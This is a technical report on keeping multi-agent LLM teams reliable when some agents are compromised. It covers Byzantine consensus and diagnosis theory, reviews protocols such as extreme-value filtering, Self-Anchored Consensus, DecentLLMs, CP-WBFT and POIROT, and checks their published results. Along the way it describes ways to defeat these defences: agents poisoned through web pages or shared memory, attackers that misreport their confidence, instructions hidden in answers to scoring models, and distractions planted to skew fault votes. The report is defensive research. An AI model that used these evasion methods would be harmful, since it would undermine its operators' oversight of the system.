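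Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out exactly which arrangements allow one-step diagnosis. As Lai, Tan and colleagues (2005) state the result in *Conditional Diagnosability Measures for Large Multiprocessor Systems*, a system of $n$ units is $t$-diagnosable if and only if:

1. $n \ge 2t+1$;
2. at least $t$ other units test each unit;
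3. for every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, and every set $X$ of $n-2t+p$ units, the members of $X$ together test more than $p$ units outside $X$.

The second condition is necessary because, if fewer than $t$ agents test the coder, they could all be compromised, and the team could not establish the coder's status. To see why the third is necessary, suppose that the planner, the researcher, the coder and the reviewer all test each other and the reporter, but the reporter tests nobody. For $t=2$ the first two conditions hold, but the third fails at $p=0$ because the set that contains only the reporter tests no one. The planner and the researcher can then accuse the coder and the reviewer, and vice versa, while all four vouch for the reporter. The team has five members, but the vote is again tied two against two because the reporter does not test anyone.

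Equivalently, for any two different sets $F_1$ and $F_2$ of at most $t$ suspects each, at least one unit outside both sets must test a unit that belongs to exactly one of them. That tester is honest whichever set is the compromised one, so its verdict rules out one of the two. In the example, the only agent outside both pairs of suspects is the silent reporter.

An agent doesn't need to test every other agent. Preparata and colleagues show that a system of $n = 2t+1$ units is $t$-diagnosable if each unit tests the next $t$ units around a ring. For five agents and $t=2$, this takes 10 tests instead of 20.

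Units can also diagnose faults without the supervisor, although this takes more tests. In Thulasiraman and Su's NEW_SELF algorithm, each unit accepts reports only from neighbours it has tested and found fault-free, so reliable reports travel along chains of honest units. If $t+1$ others test each unit, one more than in the centralised model, every honest unit can work out which units are faulty. Somebody still has to act on the diagnosis. *Properties of c-Correctability in Self-Diagnosing Systems* treats removing the faulty units as a separate problem, even when the most common view among the units is guaranteed to be correct.

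### When honest agents make mistakes

An honest LLM agent that reviews a colleague's work will sometimes reach the wrong verdict. Suppose that each honest voter picks the right one of two options with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five honest voters are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942$$

The group is right 94.2% of the time and each member only 80%. If two of the five always vote for the wrong option, the majority is right only when all three honest voters are, which happens with probability $0.8^3$, or 51.2%. Adding honest voters helps, but slowly:

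| Voters | Always vote wrongly | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 94.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 51.2% |
| 7 | 2 | 73.7% |
| 9 | 2 | 85.2% |
| 11 | 2 | 91.4% |
| 13 | 2 | 95.0% |

A group needs 13 voters to make up for two hostile ones, and that is enough only if the attacker gains none of the added voters. If two in five voters remain hostile, enlarging the group makes the majority less accurate. With 25 voters, ten of them hostile, the majority is right only 39.8% of the time. Honest voters make up 60% of the group and are right 80% of the time, so on average 48% of all votes are correct, which is less than half. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to that average. Larger groups would help only if honest voters were right more than 83.3% of the time.

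Accusation votes are affected more, because they need a correct result about every member. Suppose the five agents all judge each other, and the system flags any agent that at least three of its four peers accuse. The two compromised agents always accuse honest agents and clear each other. If the honest agents made no mistakes, this rule would flag only the two compromised agents. If honest verdicts are independently right 80% of the time, the system flags a given honest agent whenever at least one of its two honest peers makes a mistake, which has a probability of $1-0.8^2$, or 36%. It catches a given compromised agent only if all three honest agents judge it correctly, which has a probability of $0.8^3$, or 51.2%. It classifies all five agents correctly only if all 12 verdicts from honest agents are right, which has a probability of $0.8^{12}$, or 6.9%.

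A better rule for combining the verdicts might improve on this, but it would not restore the guarantee that came with perfect tests. Thulasiraman and Su survey a probabilistic branch of the theory that aims for a very high chance of a correct diagnosis instead of certainty. Several of its results hold as the number of units tends to infinity, so they are of little use for a team of five. The calculations above also assume that honest agents make mistakes independently, which may well be untrue of agents built on the same model.

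### A limit on the attack's reach

None of the theorems requires a description of the attack. The proofs allow bad members to do anything, so it makes no difference whether the researcher was compromised through a web page, a poisoned memory or a method nobody has thought of. By contrast, Sen (2010), in *An Agent-Based Intrusion Detection System for Local Area Networks*, equipped cooperating software agents with knowledge drawn from datasets of network attacks. A vote or a diagnosis by mutual tests uses no such data, which is its main attraction when the attack is unknown.

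The theorems do require a limit on how many agents the attack compromises, and the votes can't confirm that the limit holds. Suppose the operator has assumed at most two compromised agents, but the false approval has compromised three, as in the three-to-two vote for the attacker's library. If the three vouch for each other and accuse the other two, the supervisor will take them for the honest group and flag the planner and the reporter. The supervisor couldn't detect the error from the verdicts, because two compromised agents out of five could have produced the same pattern.

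Thulasiraman and Su describe a more cautious scheme, by Vaidya and Pradhan, that locates up to $t$ faulty units. If there are more than $t$ but no more than a higher number $u$, it detects that something is wrong without locating the faults. This added detection somewhat reduces the number of faulty units it can locate. The operator still has to assume the limit $u$, but between $t$ and $u$ the system raises an alarm instead of confidently identifying the wrong agents as compromised.

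### Do LLM agents fall outside the theory?

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes the classical theory as developed for deterministic agents, whose next step is a fixed function of what they receive. An LLM agent may answer the same prompt differently each time, and nobody can reliably determine its reasons from its internal workings, so one could conclude that the theorems don't apply to it.

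Randomness and opacity in compromised agents do not prevent the use of Byzantine agreement procedures. These procedures allow a compromised agent to do anything, including behave randomly, and they use only the messages and verdicts that agents send. The difficulty is with the honest agents, because Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes his algorithm correctly. A language model that has only been given the algorithm in a prompt may skip a step or miscount the votes.

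An operator could count every such slip as Byzantine behaviour, but the group would then quickly reach the limit of faults it can tolerate. Seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members. If one is compromised and each of the other six independently departs from the procedure 20% of the time, the chance that more than two count as Byzantine is about 34%.

It is better for ordinary program code to run the voting procedure than for the model to run it. The agent supplies an opinion, and the code relays it, collects the others and computes the majority. Anand and Pappas found that prompted agents often failed to agree where agreement is theoretically achievable, and that fixed code which discarded extreme proposals largely restored agreement. The code needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, but not the exact number.

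Code can also meet the assumptions about messages. It can attach the true sender to each message, set a deadline after which a message counts as missing, and sign messages with a key that the model never sees. Recording who wrote each entry extends the same protection to the shared memory. But a signature proves only who sent a message, so the compromised researcher's recommendation would still carry a valid one.

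Code helps less with other assumptions, which concern the content of the answers. According to Lamport and colleagues, majority voting achieves reliability on the assumption that all nonfaulty processors produce the same output from the same input. But two honest LLM agents may recommend different libraries after reading the same pages. Code can restrict them to a fixed list of options, so that different wordings of one answer count as the same vote, but it can't make them choose the same option. Such honest disagreement also undermines the comparison model, a variant of system-level diagnosis in which a mismatch between two units' outputs means that at least one is faulty.

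Some claims have perfect tests. A program can check whether a downloaded file is identical to the published one, whether a script passes its tests, or whether the security team signed an approval. In the invoice example, the signature check alone would expose the false note. No comparable program can determine whether a colleague recommended a library in good faith. The assumption that faults are permanent is also doubtful, because hidden instructions may take effect only when the task involves invoices. An agent could then be honest when tested on one task and compromised on the next.

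Code around a single agent can't provide a limit on the number of compromised agents, but the design of the whole system can provide some basis for one. For example, the system could let only two of the five agents read outside web pages and keep what those two write out of the other three agents' memory. The limit is only as reliable as the list of connections it is based on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents built their message board on a package cache that would not have been on such a list.

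## Consensus protocols that limit the influence of compromised agents

A protocol can protect a group's decision only if the honest agents can reach one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether agents could reach a decision that should be easy. The agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and none had a reason to prefer one number to another.

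### Can LLM agents agree on a number?

Each honest agent began with a random number. In every round it sent everyone a number and a short justification, read what the others had sent, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues counted a run as *valid consensus* if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

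In 600 runs without any Byzantine agents, groups reached valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. Groups on Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and groups on the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. On Qwen3-14B, a prompt that mentioned possible Byzantine agents lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Ordinary code would solve this version of the game every time. All agents receive the same numbers, so if each one adopted the lowest number from the first round, they would all agree by the second round.

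Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. They report that even one made the success rate collapse. The groups rarely stopped on an invalid result, and most failed runs reached round 50 without agreement.

The game's design partly explains these stalls. The Byzantine agents were told that a stall counted as a win and were advised to vote to continue. With four of them among 12 agents, stopping took eight votes, so a single honest agent voting to continue could keep the game going. This can't explain the failures with one Byzantine agent, because six of the eight honest votes would then have been enough to stop. The honest agents' instructions may also have contributed. They stated that all agents must propose the same number to win, although the rule counted only the honest ones. An honest agent that took this literally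 would have waited for the attacker to propose the same number.

The results are therefore weak evidence about attackers who want a particular outcome. In the invoice example, the attacker gains nothing if the team never chooses a library. The size of the disruption also varies a lot between experiments. In a small preliminary test in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups reached consensus in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with a prompted attacker and 83% with one trained to disrupt them.

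### Discarding the extreme values

Anand and Pappas used a similar game but removed the vote on stopping. Fifteen honest agents, running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, played a fixed number of rounds and succeeded if they all held the same number at the end. Under the 3f+1 bound, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven Byzantine ones, for a total of 22 = 3 × 7 + 1, but the prompted agents often failed with fewer. In one set of ten runs per setting, they agreed seven times without attackers, once with two attackers and three times with four. With six attackers they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

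The remedy comes from 1980s research on approximate agreement. Before an agent sees the numbers from the previous round, code removes the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine agents the operator wants the system to tolerate.

Suppose five honest agents hold 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26, and two Byzantine agents try to drive them apart. The Byzantine agents send 48 and 49 to one honest agent, and 1 and 2 to another. With $f=2$, one round looks like this:

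| | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Values received, including its own | 18, 20, 21, 23, 26, 48, 49 | 1, 2, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26 |
| Average without the filter | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Values left after the filter | 21, 23, 26 | 18, 20, 21 |
| Average with the filter | 23.3 | 19.7 |

The honest values were at most 8 apart at first. If each recipient adopts the plain average, their values end up 13.4 apart, so the attack has increased their disagreement. With the filter, they end up 3.7 apart, and further rounds bring them closer.

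The filter also keeps the result within the range of the honest values. If a number above 26, the highest honest value, survived, the filter would have removed two others at least as high. All three would have to come from Byzantine agents, but there are only two such agents. The same argument applies at the lower end.

Classical algorithms compute the next value from the filtered list with a fixed formula, such as the average in this example. Anand and Pappas instead let the language model choose its next number after reading the filtered list. They tested two and four attackers at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The filter produced agreement in all ten runs for five of these six combinations, and in nine of ten for the sixth.

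Overestimating the number of attackers does little harm in this game. With $f$ fixed at 6, the agents agreed in every run, whether there were zero, two or four attackers. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The filter therefore helped even when there were no attackers. With 15 agents, removing six numbers from each end leaves at most three, which are probably close together, so the agents have little left to disagree about. Some of the filter's success against attackers may come from this narrower choice rather than from removing the attackers' numbers.

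The filter also kept working with more than seven attackers, where it has no theoretical guarantee. Anand and Pappas explain that their attackers pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and that nobody had told them about the filter. A cleverer attacker could propose numbers inside the honest range. If both Byzantine agents in the example said 26, the filter would leave 21, 23 and 26, the same list as when they said 48 and 49. Such attackers could pull the group towards the top of the honest range, but not beyond it.

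When Anand and Pappas tried the filter on a network with some links missing, it made little difference, because the unfiltered agents already agreed in most runs. A greater restriction is that the filter needs answers that can be ordered from lowest to highest, so it can't be used when agents are choosing a software library, for example.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, make filtering possible for other kinds of answers by having each agent score what it receives. They call their protocol Self-Anchored Consensus, because the score of an agent's own answer determines which other answers it may discard. It works as follows:

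1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question alone and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. **Exchange.** It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents with which it shares a link.
3. **Score.** It prompts its own model to solve the problem independently and then score each neighbour's answer. It ignores any confidence that the neighbours claim.
4. **Drop.** Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are no more than $F$.
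5. **Revise.** Its model reads the question, the agent's current answer and the remaining answers with their scores, then keeps or changes the answer.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments. Suppose the coder scores its own answer 0.7, the planner's 0.9, the reporter's 0.8, the reviewer's 0.6 and the researcher's 0.2. With $F=2$, the coder discards the reviewer's and researcher's answers, although the reviewer may be honest. If the coder had scored its own answer 0.5, it would have discarded only the researcher's. The coder chooses again in every round, and the other agents may choose differently, so the protocol never determines which agents are compromised.

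#### Which networks can afford to drop messages

If every agent ignores some of its neighbours, the group could split into parts that no longer influence each other. Lee and colleagues prevent this in Self-Anchored Consensus by requiring an $(F+1)$-robust graph. A graph is *r-robust* if, for every two disjoint, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. In an $(F+1)$-robust graph, even if each agent ignores up to $F$ neighbours, at least one agent's answers can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

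A complete graph of five agents is 3-robust, so it allows $F=2$. Of any two groups with no shared members, the smaller has at most two agents, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside the group. A star is only 1-robust because two outer agents, each taken as a group of one, have only the hub as a neighbour. It therefore allows only $F=0$, since an outer agent that ignored the hub would hear from nobody.

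The protocol also assumes that each reliable agent has at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours. Lee and colleagues count honest agents with weak models as Byzantine, because their wrong answers can mislead others as an attacker's can. Under these conditions, every answer that survives a reliable agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from the reliable agents. The guarantee doesn't cover whether answers are correct, so an attacker's wrong answer survives if the agent's model scores it highly. Lee and colleagues also don't prove that the agents will end up agreeing.

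#### Results against an easy attacker

Most of the experiments used seven agents: four on a stronger model, two on a weaker one and one attacker. For HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, there were four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers. The table gives accuracy for complete graphs before and after six rounds.

| Test | Strong agents | Weak agents | Majority of honest agents, after |
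|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH test set | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% | 75% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% → 93% | none | 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus prevented a collapse on all five tests and helped the weaker agents on every test that included them. The stronger agents improved only on MATH-500. On HMMT-25, discussion made the results worse. Four of the seven agents were honest and initially answered every problem correctly, so a majority vote on the initial answers would have been right every time.

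The attackers were also easy to resist. In each round they sent a stored answer to an unrelated question, which a model that solves the problem itself has good reason to reject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this type of attack. An attacker could instead submit a plausible solution with one subtle error, or include instructions to the scoring model in its answer, which that model has to read. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent can give low scores to correct answers and stay wrong despite having reliable neighbours.

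### Scoring without a leader

In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent relies on its own scores, so one model's misjudgement can mislead it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a protocol that combines scores from several agents. Jo designed it as an alternative to protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. Several malicious leaders in a row can delay a leader-based protocol, and the group may accept a mediocre proposal even when another agent has a better answer.

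DecentLLMs divides the agents into workers and evaluators. The workers answer the question in parallel without talking to each other. Every evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and sends its scores to the other evaluators. For each answer $i$, this gives one list of five numbers $A_i^k$ from each evaluator $k$. The protocol combines the lists into their *geometric median*, the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to all of them:

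$$s_i = \arg\min_z \sum_{k} \lVert z - A_i^k \rVert$$

The answer with the highest combined score wins. An evaluator can't move the geometric median very far by submitting an extreme score, as long as most evaluators are honest. In an example that Jo reports, eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a Byzantine one gave it 0. The Byzantine score lowered the plain average from 88.8 to 78.9, but the combined score was 88.2.

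The protocol assumes an honest majority among the workers and another among the evaluators. Jo tested the limit by adding Byzantine evaluators to the same example, where they gave full marks to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to all others. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer when six of the 15 evaluators were Byzantine, which is Jo's stated limit for that number of evaluators. With seven, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, even though the other eight evaluators were honest.

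This test covered a single question, and the attack was again easy to spot because the Byzantine workers inserted advertisements into their answers and altered numbers at random. Jo acknowledges that this left clear signs of malicious content. Honest answers were harder to judge, and in the example a wrong one came fourth with 83.0 points while a correct one received only 55.6.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for voting that requires two-thirds of the agents and 50 for majority voting. Jo calculated the two voting scores by assuming that the leader always proposes an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list, just good enough to win the vote, rather than by running real leaders. Part of the advantage comes from this assumption. The speed comparison also assumed that malicious leaders serve one after another.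 DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus however many Byzantine agents there were, while the times for the leader-based protocols grew almost in proportion to that number.

### Letting confidence outweigh the majority

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that a protocol called CP-WBFT (Confidence Probing-based Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerant) has much greater tolerance and works when six of seven agents are malicious. The protocol relies on each agent's confidence in its answer, which they obtain in two ways.

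In the *prompted* version, each agent states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The *hidden-state* version estimates confidence from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer as the model writes. Zheng and colleagues average these lists over the words of the answer, compress the result from typically 4,096 numbers to 256, and feed it to a probe, a simple classifier trained on answers labelled as right or wrong. The probe classified about 85% of answers correctly on arithmetic word problems it hadn't seen.

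Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. If $m$ agents then support an answer, with confidences $c_1$ to $c_m$, the answer's score is their average:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m}$$

The answer with the highest average confidence wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. In an illustration from Zheng and colleagues, two agents support one answer with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and a third supports another with 0.80. The third agent's answer wins because 0.80 is higher than the first answer's average of 0.50.

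#### What the six "malicious" agents did

Zheng and colleagues tested CP-WBFT on word problems from GSM8K and on questions from XSTest, which checks how models handle requests that sound dangerous. Many of these requests are harmless, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents, one of which was honest, before and after the protocol.

| Topology | Prompted, GSM8K | Prompted, XSTest | Hidden-state, either task |
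|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, honest hub | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Random graph | 64% → 91% | 24% → 23% | 14% → 57% |
| Layered graph | 66% → 79% | 30% → 36% | 14% → 57% |
| Tree | 59% → 73% | 20% → 9% | 14% → 57% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
| Star, malicious hub | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% | 14% → 29% |

The prompted version lowered accuracy on XSTest in three of the seven arrangements. An extended version of the paper, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also reports a fall on GSM8K from 62.0% to 60.7% in a tree where 14 of the 15 agents were malicious.

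The malicious agents were weaker models that weren't trying to deceive anyone. The prompted tests used GPT-3.5-turbo as the malicious model and GPT-4o-mini as the honest one, and the hidden-state tests used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in the same roles. The paper's attack strategies cover only the malicious agents' positions in the network, and the GSM8K prompt told agents to assess their confidence honestly. In this report's terms, the malicious agents were faulty, not compromised.

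In the prompted tests on GSM8K, the malicious agents were often right. A single honest agent can contribute at most 14.3 percentage points to the average accuracy of seven agents. The complete graph started at an average accuracy of 70%, so its six malicious agents must have averaged at least 65%. The tree started at 59%, so its malicious agents must also have been right more than half the time.

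Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The starting accuracy of 14% in the hidden-state tests is about one in seven, as expected if the honest Llama 3.1 agent was always right and the other six agents were always wrong. In that case, a rule that always followed the Llama 3.1 agent would have scored 100%.

The final hidden-state figures mostly reflect how many neighbours the honest agent had. In the star with a malicious hub, 29% is two of the seven agents, which fits an honest outer agent that convinced only the hub. In the chain, 43% is three of seven, which fits an honest agent and its two neighbours. The group's selected answer was still correct every time because the selection rule compares all agents' confidence. Whoever applies this rule must therefore be able to read every agent's confidence, including that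 of agents with no direct link.

#### A single dishonest agent

The prompted version fails when an agent misstates its confidence. If six honest agents support the right answer with 0.9 confidence and one attacker claims 1.0 for a wrong answer, the attacker's answer wins. Lee and colleagues ran this attack against CP-WBFT, using the same unrelated answers as in their tests of Self-Anchored Consensus. On AIME 2025, with one attacker among seven agents in a complete graph, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to zero. The majority of honest agents was right on only 17% of the common-sense questions.

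A false claim of confidence would not directly affect the hidden-state version, which ignores what the agent says about itself. But the operator must read the agent's hidden states and trust that they are genuine. This is possible for models on the operator's own computers, but not for agents that other companies offer only through a text interface. The probe is also trained to recognise wrong answers, not malicious ones. An agent that has accepted a false premise from a poisoned memory might be quite confident, and the experiments didn't include such a case.

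#### Why the classical bound still stands

The classical limit of fewer than one-third malicious agents applies to guarantees of agreement against everything that Byzantine agents might do. Zheng and colleagues present the tolerance of six malicious agents out of seven as far exceeding this limit, but refuting it would require a protocol that guarantees agreement under the same assumptions against every possible attack. Success against one behaviour shows only that this behaviour was not harmful enough to make the protocol fail. Anand and Pappas make this point about their own filter when it works beyond the limit.

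Zheng and colleagues' test with six bad agents out of seven has only one honest agent. The classical bound concerns whether honest agents reach the same decision, which is trivial when there is only one. Zheng and colleagues instead measured whether the group selects the correct answer to a question, and they used information that the classical theorem does not provide for, such as readings from inside the other agents' models. When Lee and colleagues attacked the prompted version with an agent that actually lied, one attacker in seven was enough to defeat it, although classical agreement procedures can withstand two.

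### Assumptions and costs

These protocols don't need examples of attacks. Unlike the trust-adaptive defence, they also don't need an operator to ask test questions with known answers while the system runs. The table compares the assumptions they rely on instead. Its overhead figures assume one question and a complete graph of seven agents, with ten rounds for the extreme-value filter, six for Self-Anchored Consensus and a single exchange for CP-WBFT. For DecentLLMs, they assume seven workers and seven evaluators.

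| Protocol | Limit on bad agents | Requirement for answers | Needs model internals | Model calls | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value filter | At most $f$, with $n \ge 3f+1$ | Answers are numbers | No | 70 | 420 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | At most $F$ among each reliable agent's neighbours | Each agent can judge answers | No | 91 | 252 |
| DecentLLMs | Fewer than half of the workers and of the evaluators | Evaluators can judge answers | No | 14 | 91 |
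| CP-WBFT, prompted | None stated | Agents report their confidence honestly | No | 7 | 42 |
| CP-WBFT, hidden-state | None stated | A probe can tell right answers from wrong ones | Yes | 7 | 42 |

The message counts leave out some overhead, such as the additional messages DecentLLMs needs to ensure that a Byzantine worker can't send different answers to different evaluators. The messages also differ in size. The extreme-value filter only needs single numbers, while Self-Anchored Consensus passes on whole answers, which every agent's model has to read in each round. A network with fewer links would reduce this traffic, but the robustness condition requires more links as $F$ grows.

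Self-Anchored Consensus and DecentLLMs work best where a model can check an answer by solving the problem itself, as in mathematics. A model can't check the choice of an invoice library this way. The coder's model could compare features and documentation, but it can't tell from the researcher's message whether the library contains malicious code. The false approval in the shared memory might even raise the score of the attacker's library.

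Even where answers can be checked, the extra rounds must improve results enough to justify the additional model calls. Lee and colleagues' formula gives 91 calls for each HMMT-25 problem, whereas a plain majority vote on the first answers takes seven and would have been more accurate.

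## Agents that vote on which peer is at fault

The consensus protocols limit how much a compromised agent can affect a decision, but operators can't reliably use them to identify which agent to remove. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents themselves vote on which part of the system had failed, and measured how the vote changed when agents first read one another's suspicions or questioned one another.

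### From a list of suspects to an accusation

POIROT runs after a session has gone wrong. It has five phases:

1. **List the suspects.** A separate language model reads a description of the system and lists every component in which a failure could start. The list covers hardware, software and people as well as agents.
2. **Assess independently.** Each agent rereads the part of the log that it took part in. It reports on its own conduct, on anything odd in the conduct of others, and on whom it suspects.
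3. **Question peers.** The agents read a summary of all the reports, including a list of the components that several agents flagged. They can then question one another, with a limit of eight model calls per agent.
4. **Vote privately.** Each agent accuses any number of components, or none, without seeing the other votes.
5. **Add up the votes.** A formula gives each vote a weight and each component a score.

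With $N$ components on the list, the vote $v_i$ of agent $i$ is a row of $N$ digits, with a 1 for every component it accuses and a 0 for the rest. A second row, $p_i$, has a single 1 in the agent's own place. The distance $d$ is the number of places in which the two rows differ. The weight $w_i$ of the vote and the score $S_j$ of component $j$ are

$$w_i = \beta + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d(p_i, v_i)}{N}\right), \qquad S_j = \sum_i w_i\, v_{ij}$$

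All the experiments set $\beta = 0.25$, so weights lie between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that accuses only itself gets the highest weight, on the assumption that it knows its own work best.

Suppose the invoice team votes after the attacker's library has caused trouble. The list has six entries, the five agents and the shared memory.

| Voter | Accuses | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | researcher | 2 | 0.58 |
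| Researcher | coder | 2 | 0.58 |
| Coder | researcher, shared memory | 3 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer | itself | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reporter | nobody | 1 | 0.67 |

The researcher scores 0.58 + 0.50 = 1.08, the reviewer 0.75, the coder 0.58 and the memory 0.50. The reporter's weight has no effect because its vote contains only zeros. The team therefore blames the researcher, as it would if every vote counted equally. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' data, replacing the weights with a plain count also changed no verdicts.

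POIROT then selects the $k$ components with the highest scores, where $k$ is the true number of culprits. The experimenters knew this number because their cases were labelled, but an operator investigating a real failure usually wouldn't know it.

### The cases and the single judge

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used three sets of cases:

- **Who&When** supplied 121 failures from systems of two to four agents. The failures had occurred naturally, and human experts had labelled the agent responsible.
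- **RehabTeam** simulates a clinic in which three agents plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. The experimenters made a particular agent, a sensor or a parent the source of the trouble, alone or in combination. They ran 15 scenarios ten times each, with seven possible culprits.
- **TradingAgents** has 12 agents that analyse a stock and decide on a trade. The experimenters planted one of six faults in each run, such as an invented corporate scandal in the news analysis. They ran each fault 17 times, with 15 possible culprits.

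The last two form BLAME, a benchmark that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues built for this study. They compared POIROT with a single language model that read the entire log and named the culprits in one step. In each comparison, the agents and this judge used the same model, either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B or GPT-OSS 20B.

The experimenters took the vote at four points to find out which phases help. Agents voted after reading only their part of the log, after writing their own assessment, after reading everyone's assessments, or after questioning. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the verdict matched the true culprits exactly.

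| Cases and model | Single judge | From the log | Own assessment | All assessments | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek | 30.6 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 49.6 | 53.7 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 50.4 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek | 17.3 | 32.0 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 29.3 |
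| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 29.3 | 30.7 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek | 53.9 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 36.3 | 66.7 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 53.9 | 50.0 |

A private vote taken right after independent assessment beat the single judge in all nine rows, by 7 to 50 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in every row except Who&When with GPT-OSS 120B.

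The 50-point gain came from TradingAgents with GPT-OSS 120B. There, the judge blamed the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that reads company accounts, in 85 of 102 runs, although that analyst was at fault in only 17. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the length of the logs. Each voter had a shorter log to read, which may explain much of voting's advantage.

The comparison also favours the vote because POIROT was given the number of culprits, whereas the judge had to decide how many to name, and one name too many made its answer wrong. The voters often named too many agents as well. In the full protocol on TradingAgents with DeepSeek, no agent's own votes were exactly right more than 8% of the time, but the group's verdict was right in 66.7% of runs because the count kept only the top name.

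The independent vote used 5 to 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the judge on the two BLAME systems. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran the judge only once per case, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from asking the agents who did the work and how much from asking several times. I'd want to see a panel of outside judges that know $k$ tested with the same number of tokens. The researchers also chose the shortened protocol after seeing these results, so it still needs a test on new cases.

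Every test case contained a fault, and the agents' prompts included this fact, so the experiments don't measure the false-positive rate on healthy sessions. With $k=1$, POIROT would name a culprit in a healthy session if even one agent made an accusation.

### How discussion spoils the vote

When agents on TradingAgents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy fell by 49 points with two of the models and by 13 points with the third. The data feed in these sessions included company results from after the simulated date, a harmless oddity that most agents mentioned in their assessments. Agents that voted alone mostly accused the component whose problem they considered most serious, which was usually the real culprit. After reading that many peers had flagged the Fundamentals Analyst, agents tended to add that analyst to their vote. For four of the five faults that lay elsewhere,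 the group using DeepSeek then blamed the analyst in at least 16 of 17 runs.

Most of these agents kept their own suspicion. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of votes added an innocent component, typically while still naming the culprit. The same could happen to the invoice team. Everyone can see the false approval in the shared memory, so suppose each agent adds the memory to its earlier accusation, and the reporter now accuses only the memory. The memory then scores 2.75 and the researcher 1.00. Although no agent has withdrawn an accusation, the team now blames the memory, where the damage is visible, instead of the agent that caused it.

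The loss of accuracy was specific to TradingAgents. On the other two sets of cases, reading the assessments changed accuracy by between −5.3 and +2.5 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But votes became less independent in all nine rows, with the share of cases in which all agents cast the same vote rising from between 0% and 39% to between 30% and 79%. Whether this does harm seems to depend on whether something conspicuous and irrelevant attracts the votes, and an attacker could plant such a distraction.

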